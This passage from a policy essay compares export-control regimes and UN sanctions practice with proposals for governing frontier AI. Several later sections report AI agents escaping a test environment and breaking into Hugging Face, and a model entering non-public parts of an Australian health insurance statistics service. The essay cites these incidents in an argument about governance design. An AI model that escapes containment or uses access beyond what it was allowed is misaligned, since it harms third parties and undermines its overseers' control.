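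Supporters of the controls answer that they affect less than 1% of world trade and that governments refuse only a small percentage of licence applications. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) that this 1% is the most advanced technology, and that most refused applications come from developing countries. China is right that the share of all trade is a poor measure. The refusal rate is also misleading, because a firm that expects a refusal may not apply.

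The suppliers' better reply is that the three weapons treaties don't oblige anyone to hand over technology and require importing states to meet conditions first. Some suppliers also cite studies showing that countries with export controls take part in more high-technology trade. That correlation is weak support, since a country with a large electronics industry has more reason to adopt controls. SIPRI found that sanctions often restrict access to technology more than export controls do, and that other obstacles also matter.

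China's position is also less hostile to the groups than its votes suggest. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in its working paper it accepts that states have a sovereign right to control exports. China needs that right too, since it restricted its rare earth exports in 2025. It objects mainly to American controls on advanced chips, and it warned that rebuilding something like CoCom would lead the existing groups "to a dead end". By late 2024, SIPRI saw few if any signs that the resolutions had harmed the groups' work. It saw a larger danger that countries outside the groups might stop adopting their standards.

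### How the lists became binding for two countries

The UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 gave the groups' lists only slight recognition. Its definition of related materials includes the vague word "arrangements", its preamble welcomes such arrangements, and it calls on states to develop national control lists "when necessary". The WTO secretariat notes that the resolution's committee has only acknowledged that suitable lists are publicly available.

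The Council was no more specific in resolution 1887 of 2009, on nuclear weapons. The text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calls for stricter national controls on technology for making nuclear fuel and encourages exporters to consider whether a buyer has accepted the IAEA's more intrusive inspections. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made acceptance of those inspections a general condition for selling the most sensitive fuel technology. Here the Council's recommendation came before the group's stricter rule, though club rules usually come first.

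The sanctions on individual countries were much stricter. In October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, resolution 1718 made the nuclear and missile lists binding for trade with that country. The sanctions committee soon added a chemical and biological list based on the Australia Group's. Malaysia had no general law on strategic exports until 2010, but from October 2006 it had to stop its firms from selling listed missile parts to North Korea. The WTO secretariat points out that such sanctions can in practice oblige a country to introduce export controls.

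The Council used the same method against Iran that December, in resolution 1737. The resolution exempted some equipment for light-water reactors, the type Russia was then building at Bushehr. Russia, a permanent member, had therefore protected its own contract before the list became binding on all states.

The Council had incorporated fixed editions of the groups' lists, so the binding lists went out of date as the groups revised their own. The North Korea committee first replaced its nuclear and missile lists in 2009, and the Council replaced them again in January 2013. When the Council endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, it referred to the most recent lists "as updated by the Security Council", so a supplier group's revision still wasn't binding until the Council accepted it.

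Both cases also show how much incorporation depends on continued agreement among the permanent members. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the North Korean sanctions and reported on violations. The panel closed the following month, though the duties stayed in force. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 resolution to restore the earlier sanctions on Iran, including the lists. Russia and China rejected the step as invalid, so the permanent members disagree about whether the lists are binding in dealings with Iran.

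### Why Singapore copied the lists

Singapore belongs to none of the four groups, yet its law controls the goods on all four sets of lists. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act took effect in January 2003, more than a year before resolution 1540. The Act at first covered a limited range of goods, but in 2008 the government extended its control list to match the groups' lists. Singapore's list closely follows the European Union's combined list and uses the same codes. For example, both list the Australia Group's corrosion-resistant reactor vessels under 2B350.

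Singapore probably copied the list mainly for commercial reasons, though copying also saved it the work of writing and updating thousands of technical entries. The country has one of the world's busiest ports for moving containers between ships, and its factories depend on imported chipmaking equipment and other advanced machinery. If smugglers had used the port to reach Iran or North Korea, American and European officials might have hesitated to license any exports to Singapore. The government was also finishing a free trade agreement with the United States when the act took effect. Local firms need more licences under the copied list, but foreign suppliers have less reason to refuse their orders.

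Singapore passed its export-control law before Resolution 1540 was adopted, so the resolution can't explain the law, though it may have made the 2008 expansion easier to defend. Singapore acted mainly to protect its access to markets, as countries did when they changed their banking laws to get off FATF's lists. The pressure on Singapore was milder, since no export-control group publishes a list of offending countries.

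Singapore still voted for China's resolution in 2024, after abstaining on the paragraph that criticised the export-control groups. It apparently saw no contradiction between using the groups' lists and wanting fairer access to technology. SIPRI found that many states that supported the resolution or abstained also apply the lists, often after training from the United States or the EU. A state's vote is therefore a poor guide to whether it applies them.

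### Wassenaar since 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement has stayed small, but that has not protected it from deadlock. Its 42 members include Russia and Ukraine, and any change to its control lists still needed the agreement of both after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. By then, many of the other members were trying harder to keep advanced technology from Russia than from any other country.

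The deadlock was only partial. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reported changes to the entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. Earlier chairs' statements (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2023, 2024) also described the lists as "updated and improved". These updates were useful, but a group can agree on such changes for years without controlling the newest technology.

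The important additions failed to win consensus. SIPRI attributed several of these failures to a Russian veto, and found that a growing number of states and the EU adopted the controls on their own. Spain, France and Britain were among the first, in 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, some advanced chipmaking equipment and other items. It waived many of the new licence requirements for countries with equivalent controls, which gave those countries easier access to American technology. The EU added similar items to its common list in November 2025.

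Some members considered replacing the group. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes talks between American and European officials in January 2024 about either excluding Russia or carrying on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". Exclusion is difficult because Wassenaar's founding text has no procedure for it and any decision needs consensus, although FATF, which also decides by consensus, suspended Russia. Export-control officials had a simpler option, which was to write the same control-list entry into their national laws and leave the formal group as it was.

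The Australia Group has about as many members as Wassenaar and also decides by consensus, but Russia was never a member, so it can't block the group's decisions. A group's size therefore seems to matter less than whether its members still agree on whom the controls are meant to stop. Including Russia in Wassenaar made sense in 1996, when it was a major arms exporter that the West no longer treated as an enemy, but membership gave it a veto that it still held after relations worsened.

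The national controls have restored speed, but governments adopted them on different dates and not always with the same wording, so an exporter may need a licence in one allied country and not in another. Outside countries also have no say in the new lists and no single text to copy. A country that follows Wassenaar's official list misses the newest items, while one that follows the European or American list is adopting controls that China regards as aimed at it. Wassenaar's members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026, the group's thirtieth year.

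## Frontier AI commitments that could be put to the United Nations

No club of states has written rules for frontier AI comparable to FATF's forty recommendations or the Kimberley certificate. Governments and companies have produced pledges, codes and proposals, nearly all since 2023. A few contain passages that diplomats could copy into a UN resolution with little change, but most are too vague or lack the support of the governments that matter most.

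### Five tests for a candidate

The earlier cases suggest five questions to ask about any text before taking it to the United Nations:

1. Is it specific? An outsider should be able to tell whether someone has broken it. Resolution 1373 left terrorism undefined, and governments filled the gap as they liked.
2. Do the states that host the leading developers accept it? The United States and China host nearly all of them, and each has a veto in the Security Council.
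3. Does it bind states or companies? UN resolutions address states, so drafters would have to turn a company's promise into a duty on its government to regulate the company.
4. Can anyone check compliance?
5. Can its authors revise it quickly? The Kimberley Process has kept the same definition since 2002, but a threshold designed for the AI models of 2024 would already be out of date.

Governments accept vague texts more easily than specific ones, so few candidates are both specific and widely accepted.

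### Promises by companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. Four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to define the point at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below that point, and publish this in a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that point.

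That last promise is unusually strong, but each company sets its own thresholds and could keep the promise by setting them too high for any model to reach. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists, and the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with one at the end of 2025. Checking whether a company follows its framework is much harder, and nobody is assigned to do it under the commitments. Companies can revise their frameworks quickly, so they can also loosen them when a new model comes close to a threshold. Zhipu's signature did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

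The American accord of 29 September 2026 has a president's signature as well as those of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Its title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

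- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

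An auditor could check all of this, but the four layers cover how a company organises its checks and don't specify how safe a model has to be. The accord also creates no legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it and that Trump still opposes federal legislation. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord acknowledges that putting the measures into law may eventually make sense. Until then, the United States would have trouble asking other states to require by law what it leaves to companies at home.

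### Codes that governments wrote for companies

The G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process. Its eleven actions include testing models before and after release, sharing information about incidents, protecting models from theft and labelling AI-generated content. Some of the actions are impossible to break, such as giving priority to AI that helps with climate change, health and education.

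In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Organisations answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Like the early reports on resolution 1373, these are self-reports, and the OECD does not verify them. The code has more government support than most candidates. More than fifty countries have joined a "Friends Group" that backs it, but China has not.

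The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is much more specific. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to show developers one way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must always examine the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office by fixed deadlines:

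| What the incident involves | First report due after the developer learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect them. That makes the code the easiest of the candidates to enforce. However, neither of the main host governments, the United States and China, accepts it. The Trump administration pressed European governments to reject the code before it was finished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it anyway, while Meta refused, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was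 on the first list of signatories.

### Joint testing by government institutes

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of government institutes that test AI models. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya were among the founders, but China was not. Several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare results, because a small difference in language or settings can change a score. In December 2025 the members renamed the network, removing the word "safety".

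Most testing before release is still national. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements that let it evaluate companies' models before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House planned to show its framework for vetting new models only to a select group of companies. Other governments can't adopt the framework if they haven't read it, and they would find it hard to judge results based on it.

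In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) calls for many more institutes with common methods, so that an evaluation in London would be comparable with one in Nairobi. He also calls for accreditation to show companies that an institute can handle their models securely. This seems a sensible way to build expertise, and institutes can change their methods quickly. But joint testing is currently a practice, not a rule that a state or company could break. A UN text could encourage it or help pay for it.

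### The Finnish-Norwegian Call

On 21 September 2026, two days before a Security Council meeting on AI, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a statement with support from other governments. It appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
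- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers of twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The day after the call was published, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was on the list. By mid-October, Komaitis counted more than thirty countries.

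The Call is the only candidate written with the United Nations in mind, though it is among the least specific. It calls for mandatory testing for companies without specifying who would require it, and it sets no capability thresholds. A new institution could decide who requires the testing and set the thresholds later, much as the Kimberley participants worked out the details themselves, but those participants included the main producing countries from the start.

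### The US–China incident channel

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments' statements mention the channel, so it is the one proposal that both of the main host states have publicly accepted. Its duties also fall directly on states.

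Those duties are still unclear. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) covered the channel in a single sentence, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. By mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next round of talks was due that month. On 24 November Gilad Abiri (2026), in an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, was already proposing that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

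A commentary linked to China's state broadcaster, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, says the US and Chinese governments would have to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* suggests leaving clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. It also suggests putting civilian agencies in charge, because military contacts are more likely to break down in a political crisis.

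The two sides may want different things from the channel in the long run. The Chinese commentary supports giving more countries a voice. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The channel could also lapse. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the two countries held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue under the next American president. Later in 2024 they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is clear, but it concerns armed forces, not AI companies.

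### Limits on how capable models may become

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits would move over time. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

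OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts each word of an N-word passage from the words before it, and gives the correct words probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pN. Its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pN)^(−1/N). A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models without proven safeguards.

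This is much more specific than the other candidates, and an inspector with access to the model could check it in an afternoon, but perplexity may be the wrong thing to measure. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it much better at predicting text.

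Kaplan objects to the metric, and a better one might answer the objection. But a UN resolution that wrote in today's metric would be hard to amend once companies had learned to get around that metric.

| Candidate | Specific? | Accepted by the US and China? | Who has the duty | Can compliance be checked? | Quick to revise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Partly; companies choose their thresholds | Companies from both signed | Companies | Publication only | Yes, by each company |
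| Hiroshima code | Mostly not | US only | Companies | Published self-reports | Needs G7 agreement |
| EU code of practice | Yes | By neither government | Companies, under EU law | Yes, with fines under the Act | Fairly; regular reviews |
| Joint testing | Methods only | US only | Nobody yet | Others can repeat the tests | Yes |
| White House accord | On procedures, not on safety levels | US only | Companies | By auditors, without penalties | Yes |
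| Finnish-Norwegian Call | No | By neither | Companies and states | Only if states create a new body | Not yet a rule |
| US–China channel | No | Both | States | Only if a hidden incident comes out | If both agree |
| Capability limits | Yes, if companies agree on a measure | No agreement between governments | Companies | With access to the model | Meant to change |

### China's rival starting point

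China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 signatory countries. According to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), most of them are low- and middle-income countries, and the organisation emphasises development and technology transfer over safety. WAICO has members but no rules for developers yet, so the five tests can't be applied to it in the same way.

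Poorer countries have clear reasons to be drawn to WAICO. Mills cites a UN envoy's figure that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

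China presents its approach as the opposite of a club. When asked on 16 November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (China News Service, 2026). But WAICO began with fewer countries than the Finnish-Norwegian Call had by October. The two are also closer than they look, since the Call promises wider access to expertise and several developing countries signed it. A text that could win a large majority in the General Assembly would probably need both the Call's safety measures and some of the help that WAICO offers.

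### What happened when earlier AI texts spread

Two texts on AI have already gone from a small group to a much larger one. In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted principles on AI that covered fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, among other things. Less than three weeks later, ministers of the G20, which includes China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, attached them almost word for word to their own statement.

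The principles themselves lost little, because they were already so general that no government had to change anything. The G20 weakened the more practical parts. It "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the OECD's recommendations on national policy, such as investing in research. It also did not copy the OECD's instruction to one of its committees to monitor what governments did.

The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, resolution 78/265 of March 2024, is less specific than the executive order President Joe Biden had issued five months earlier. Biden's order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The resolution, which the United States drafted, has no such threshold and no duty to report. It encourages governments to promote testing before release, and it leaves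 out military AI altogether. More than 120 states co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the resolution still stands.

In both cases, the parts that spread were those that no government could fail to meet, though two cases are not many. The G20 may also be less useful this time. Stan reports that the United States has asked the group not to govern AI, whereas Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement when Britain takes over the presidency.

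### The elements that are most ready

Incident reporting is the best candidate. It appears in the Hiroshima code, the EU code, the Call and the US–China agreement, so governments on all sides have accepted the idea in some form. It doesn't require them to agree on how safe a model should be, and it can be rewritten as a duty on states with few changes. Each government would require its developers to report serious incidents, and would then warn any other country affected.

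A recent case shows why the warning should reach countries other than the US and China. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics during training and evaluation. Australia is not part of the US–China channel, so it would have no right to a warning through that channel if this happened again. Most of all, a wider agreement still needs a definition of an incident. The EU's four categories could serve as a first draft, preferably in an annex that experts can revise without renegotiating the whole agreement. Checking would remain imperfect because a government could hide an incident, but the affected country might well discover it, as victims of hacking often do.

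A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would probably meet even less opposition, but it would also change less, because Resolution 1540 already requires every state to prohibit private actors from making such weapons, whatever tools they use. A new text could explicitly include help from an AI model. It would be more useful to make developers test whether their models give that kind of help and restrict any that do. The EU code requires developers to assess this risk, and the White House accord asks companies to monitor it. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol with China to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). But publishing detailed tests could teach people how to make biological weapons, so governments would have to agree on who may see the tests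 before they could check one another's results.

Independent testing before release has wide support as a recommendation, but it is not ready to become a requirement while the United States keeps it voluntary and most countries lack an institute that can do it. Limits on capability are further off because the two companies that have discussed them most openly don't yet agree on what to measure.

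## Would the model work for frontier AI?

The Security Council could probably use the method of resolution 1540 to help keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and criminals. It is much less likely to impose rules on the companies that build frontier models. Nearly all the leading companies are in the United States and China, either of which can veto a binding decision.

The case for taking AI rules through the United Nations has four premises:

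1. A few states can write good rules.
2. Other states will need to apply them.
3. The United Nations can extend the rules to those states.
4. Extension will not ruin the rules.

### Can a few states write good rules?

Most people who have tested frontier models work in a few countries, and the Security Council heard from some of them on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control. A few governments could write such standards much faster than all 193 UN members.

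Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the companies admit to catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). In 1990 FATF could tell banks to check customers' passports, which any bank knew how to do. Nobody has an equally dependable way to keep a highly capable model under control. A small group could write useful rules on testing, security and reporting today, but a rule on how safe a model must be would involve a lot of guesswork.

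Badly chosen rules could also hurt defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. Stanciuc reports that they took about 17,600 actions there over five days. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Council his company had relied on a Chinese model to help fight them off because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. If a universal rule had made every developer stop its models from helping with hacking, Hugging Face might have had no suitable model.

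### Who needs to apply them?

Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat "none can contain alone". Thieves can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the model in any country with suitable computers. Some developers publish their weights. A company that dislikes one country's rules can build its next data centre in another.

But FATF's members feared that non-members with lax money laundering rules would give criminals a way into the members' own banks, whereas most of the danger from frontier AI currently comes from the leading countries. Adopting every existing AI rule would not have allowed Australia to stop OpenAI's agent from entering its health insurance statistics service in June 2026, because only OpenAI or the US government could have done that.

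Other states still have work to do, such as punishing misuse, guarding data centres and passing on warnings, but it is a much smaller share than they had under resolution 1373. That share will probably grow as training a model of a given ability gets cheaper and more countries become able to host a developer whose model is dangerous. This is the best reason to make a rule universal early, before those countries have companies to protect.

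### What governments told the Council

South Korea chaired an open Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that Panama called for an international framework for developing and deploying AI. Sierra Leone wanted global rules to limit the power of a few countries and companies. The United States said it would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The Stimson Center noted a marked change from December 2024, when the United States itself convened a Council debate on AI. Russia argued that work in the Council would duplicate work elsewhere.

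France convened the September 2026 meeting, which was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it gives more people access to expertise they could misuse in hacking, biology and chemistry. Any binding decision would need an argument like this, because the Council must first find a threat to the peace. Liberia, an elected member, agreed. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said that technology affecting war and sovereignty is "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

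The other permanent members wanted different things:

- The United States, represented by Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. His warning against a drift toward global governance comes from this speech.
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted companies to accept public oversight.
- Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and wanted any dialogue to take place between governments and by consensus, as Xinhua's Chinese-language report describes.
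- Britain said that governments must ensure AI is safe and companies are transparent.

It was a briefing, so nobody had to vote. But given these positions, the United States would almost certainly veto a decision setting binding rules for developers, and Russia might too.

The American refusal has an exception. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the administration was still talking to allies about responding together to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). A text about terrorists would have a better chance than one about OpenAI, though it would still take some bargaining. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports tense talks over how a Council statement on terrorism, due in September 2026 for the 25th anniversary of the 11 September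 attacks, should refer to new technology.

### The Assembly's divided vote

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, an economic committee where every UN member has a vote, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, citing the UN's press release, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42. The UN's figure is safer to use because its staff record the votes. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December, and until then it is only a committee's recommendation.

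The draft would have little effect on any developer. It affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI, supports the UN's scientific panel and its annual dialogue on AI governance, and excludes military uses. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. By contrast, the Assembly adopted the American-led resolution of March 2024 without a vote.

The 57 states that voted against the draft did not necessarily oppose AI rules. Norway voted against it two months after helping to write the Finnish-Norwegian Call, which asks the UN to explore a new AI institution. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before its discussions had begun. Canada called its own objections mainly procedural, while the United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies. Many of the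 57 probably also distrusted the sponsor.

The vote still matters for anyone who hopes to get a club's rule endorsed. Although the text was mild, only 79 states, about 41% of the UN's members, voted for it. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next dialogue, so a sponsor who paid for that might win its vote.

### Firms in two states with a veto

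Resolutions 1373 and 1540 targeted outlaws whom every government opposed, such as al-Qaida. Rules on frontier AI would bind lawful companies that the United States and China regard as national assets, and the Security Council has avoided general laws that restrict its permanent members.

But Resolution 1540 also requires the permanent members to guard their own laboratories and control their own exports. They accepted this because they already did most of it. The United States has often pressed others to adopt rules it already had. It outlawed bribery of foreign officials in 1977, twenty years before the OECD convention, and made money laundering a crime three years before the G7 set up FATF.

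An American law on frontier AI would therefore do more for a universal rule than another UN debate. As long as the White House accord of September 2026 stays voluntary, American companies would see a UN rule as a new burden. China already has binding rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content, but it would be very unlikely to let an American-led group decide when a Chinese company may release a model.

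Frontier AI also differs in what the law has to forbid. No private person has a lawful use for a nerve agent, so the Council could tell states to ban private possession outright. A frontier model can help a chemist design a medicine or a poison, so somebody has to decide which uses to forbid and revise the rules as models improve.

### Would wider adoption spoil the rules?

Amodei proposed that governments start with narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A narrow text gives negotiators fewer provisions to weaken. The 2024 resolution on AI covered almost everything and dropped the threshold and reporting duty in the American order that preceded it.

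Keeping a rule up to date is harder. The Council could order states to test "highly capable" models and let a technical body decide which models qualify. That would avoid a new vote each time the definition changed, but governments would fight over who controlled the body. Russia and China would probably reject one made up of Western states, and the United States would reject a UN agency. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios, speaking in New Delhi in February 2026, objected to subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control".

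The more serious danger is that governments would misuse the rule. Some used resolution 1373 and FATF's standard on charities as a pretext for jailing critics or closing their organisations. A duty to prevent "harmful uses of AI" would be at least as easy to misuse. For example, a government could use it to prosecute a journalist who translated leaked documents with a foreign chatbot. The rule would need to name specific acts, as the Council did in describing terrorist acts in resolution 1566, and it should name them in its binding part.

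### Three designs

| | Decision like resolution 1540 | Evaluation like FATF's | Certificate like Kimberley's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Nine Council members, with no veto | The founding members, then each state that joins | States that host most developers and customers; a UN majority to endorse it |
| Who enforces | Each state, through its own law | Reviewers, then chip exporters and cloud companies | Participants' regulators, cloud companies and chip exporters |
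| What a state without AI developers must do | Ban misuse, protect models held on its territory, report | Accept a review; know who uses its large data centres | Keep out uncertified models, or stay outside and risk its supply |
| Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in? | Barely | Yes, after the event | Only if it covered internal testing |

A decision modelled on resolution 1540 would order every state to stop private actors from using AI to make weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure, and to have effective protection against the theft of dangerous models. It could not reuse resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor unchanged, because that definition covers anyone acting without a state's lawful authority. If the Council banned such actors from holding dangerous AI capabilities, OpenAI would need its government's authorisation to exist in its present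 form. Bengio asked the Council for licensing of frontier AI, but the US government does not want it, so the ban would have to cover particular uses and unauthorised access instead.

Resolution 1540 may already allow some of this. It requires controls on "related materials", which include technology on a country's own control list if it could help make the weapons the resolution covers. In January 2025 the United States put the weights of the most advanced unpublished models on its list, then withdrew the rule that May. A government that listed weights because they could help design a pathogen could argue that resolution 1540 already required it to secure them. In 2016 the Council asked the 1540 Committee, in resolution 2325, to take note of private actors' use of rapid advances in science and technology. The committee could therefore discuss AI in its 2027 review without a new mandate, although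 any member could block a conclusion.

Open models would be the hardest point to negotiate. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can check who uses them. If publishing weights counted as giving terrorists access, the resolution would restrict a practice that China promotes and Delangue defended before the Council. If it didn't, a terrorist who couldn't steal a closed model might download an open one that was nearly as good.

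The decision would require Liberia, which has no frontier developer, to amend its criminal law and find out whether anyone in the country stores such models. If the 1540 Committee added ten fields to its matrix and each took half a day, the official who fills it in would need another five working days, which is manageable. But a rule about private actors seeking access would barely apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, because there the company's own agents got out.

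An evaluation system would deal with that problem more directly. Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed one, modelled partly on FATF, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify that a country oversees its AI industry properly, without judging individual companies. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries chips.

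Reviewers visiting the United States after July 2026 could ask whether any authority had the power to inspect OpenAI's test environment, whether it had done so, and whether it heard about the break-in from OpenAI or from the victim. From the answers, they would give one rating for law and another for results, as FATF does in its reports. This would not require a UN vote, but the American government would have to let the reviewers in.

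The effect of a bad rating would depend on who was willing to punish it. FATF has changed the laws of the Philippines far more than it has changed American rules on company ownership. This weakness harms FATF somewhat, but it would be worse in AI because the countries with the developers are the hardest to punish. A country without developers could easily fail a review for lack of staff. It would be sensible to ask such a country only for a contact point, a list of large data centres and checks on their biggest customers, much as the IAEA asks less of states with little nuclear material.

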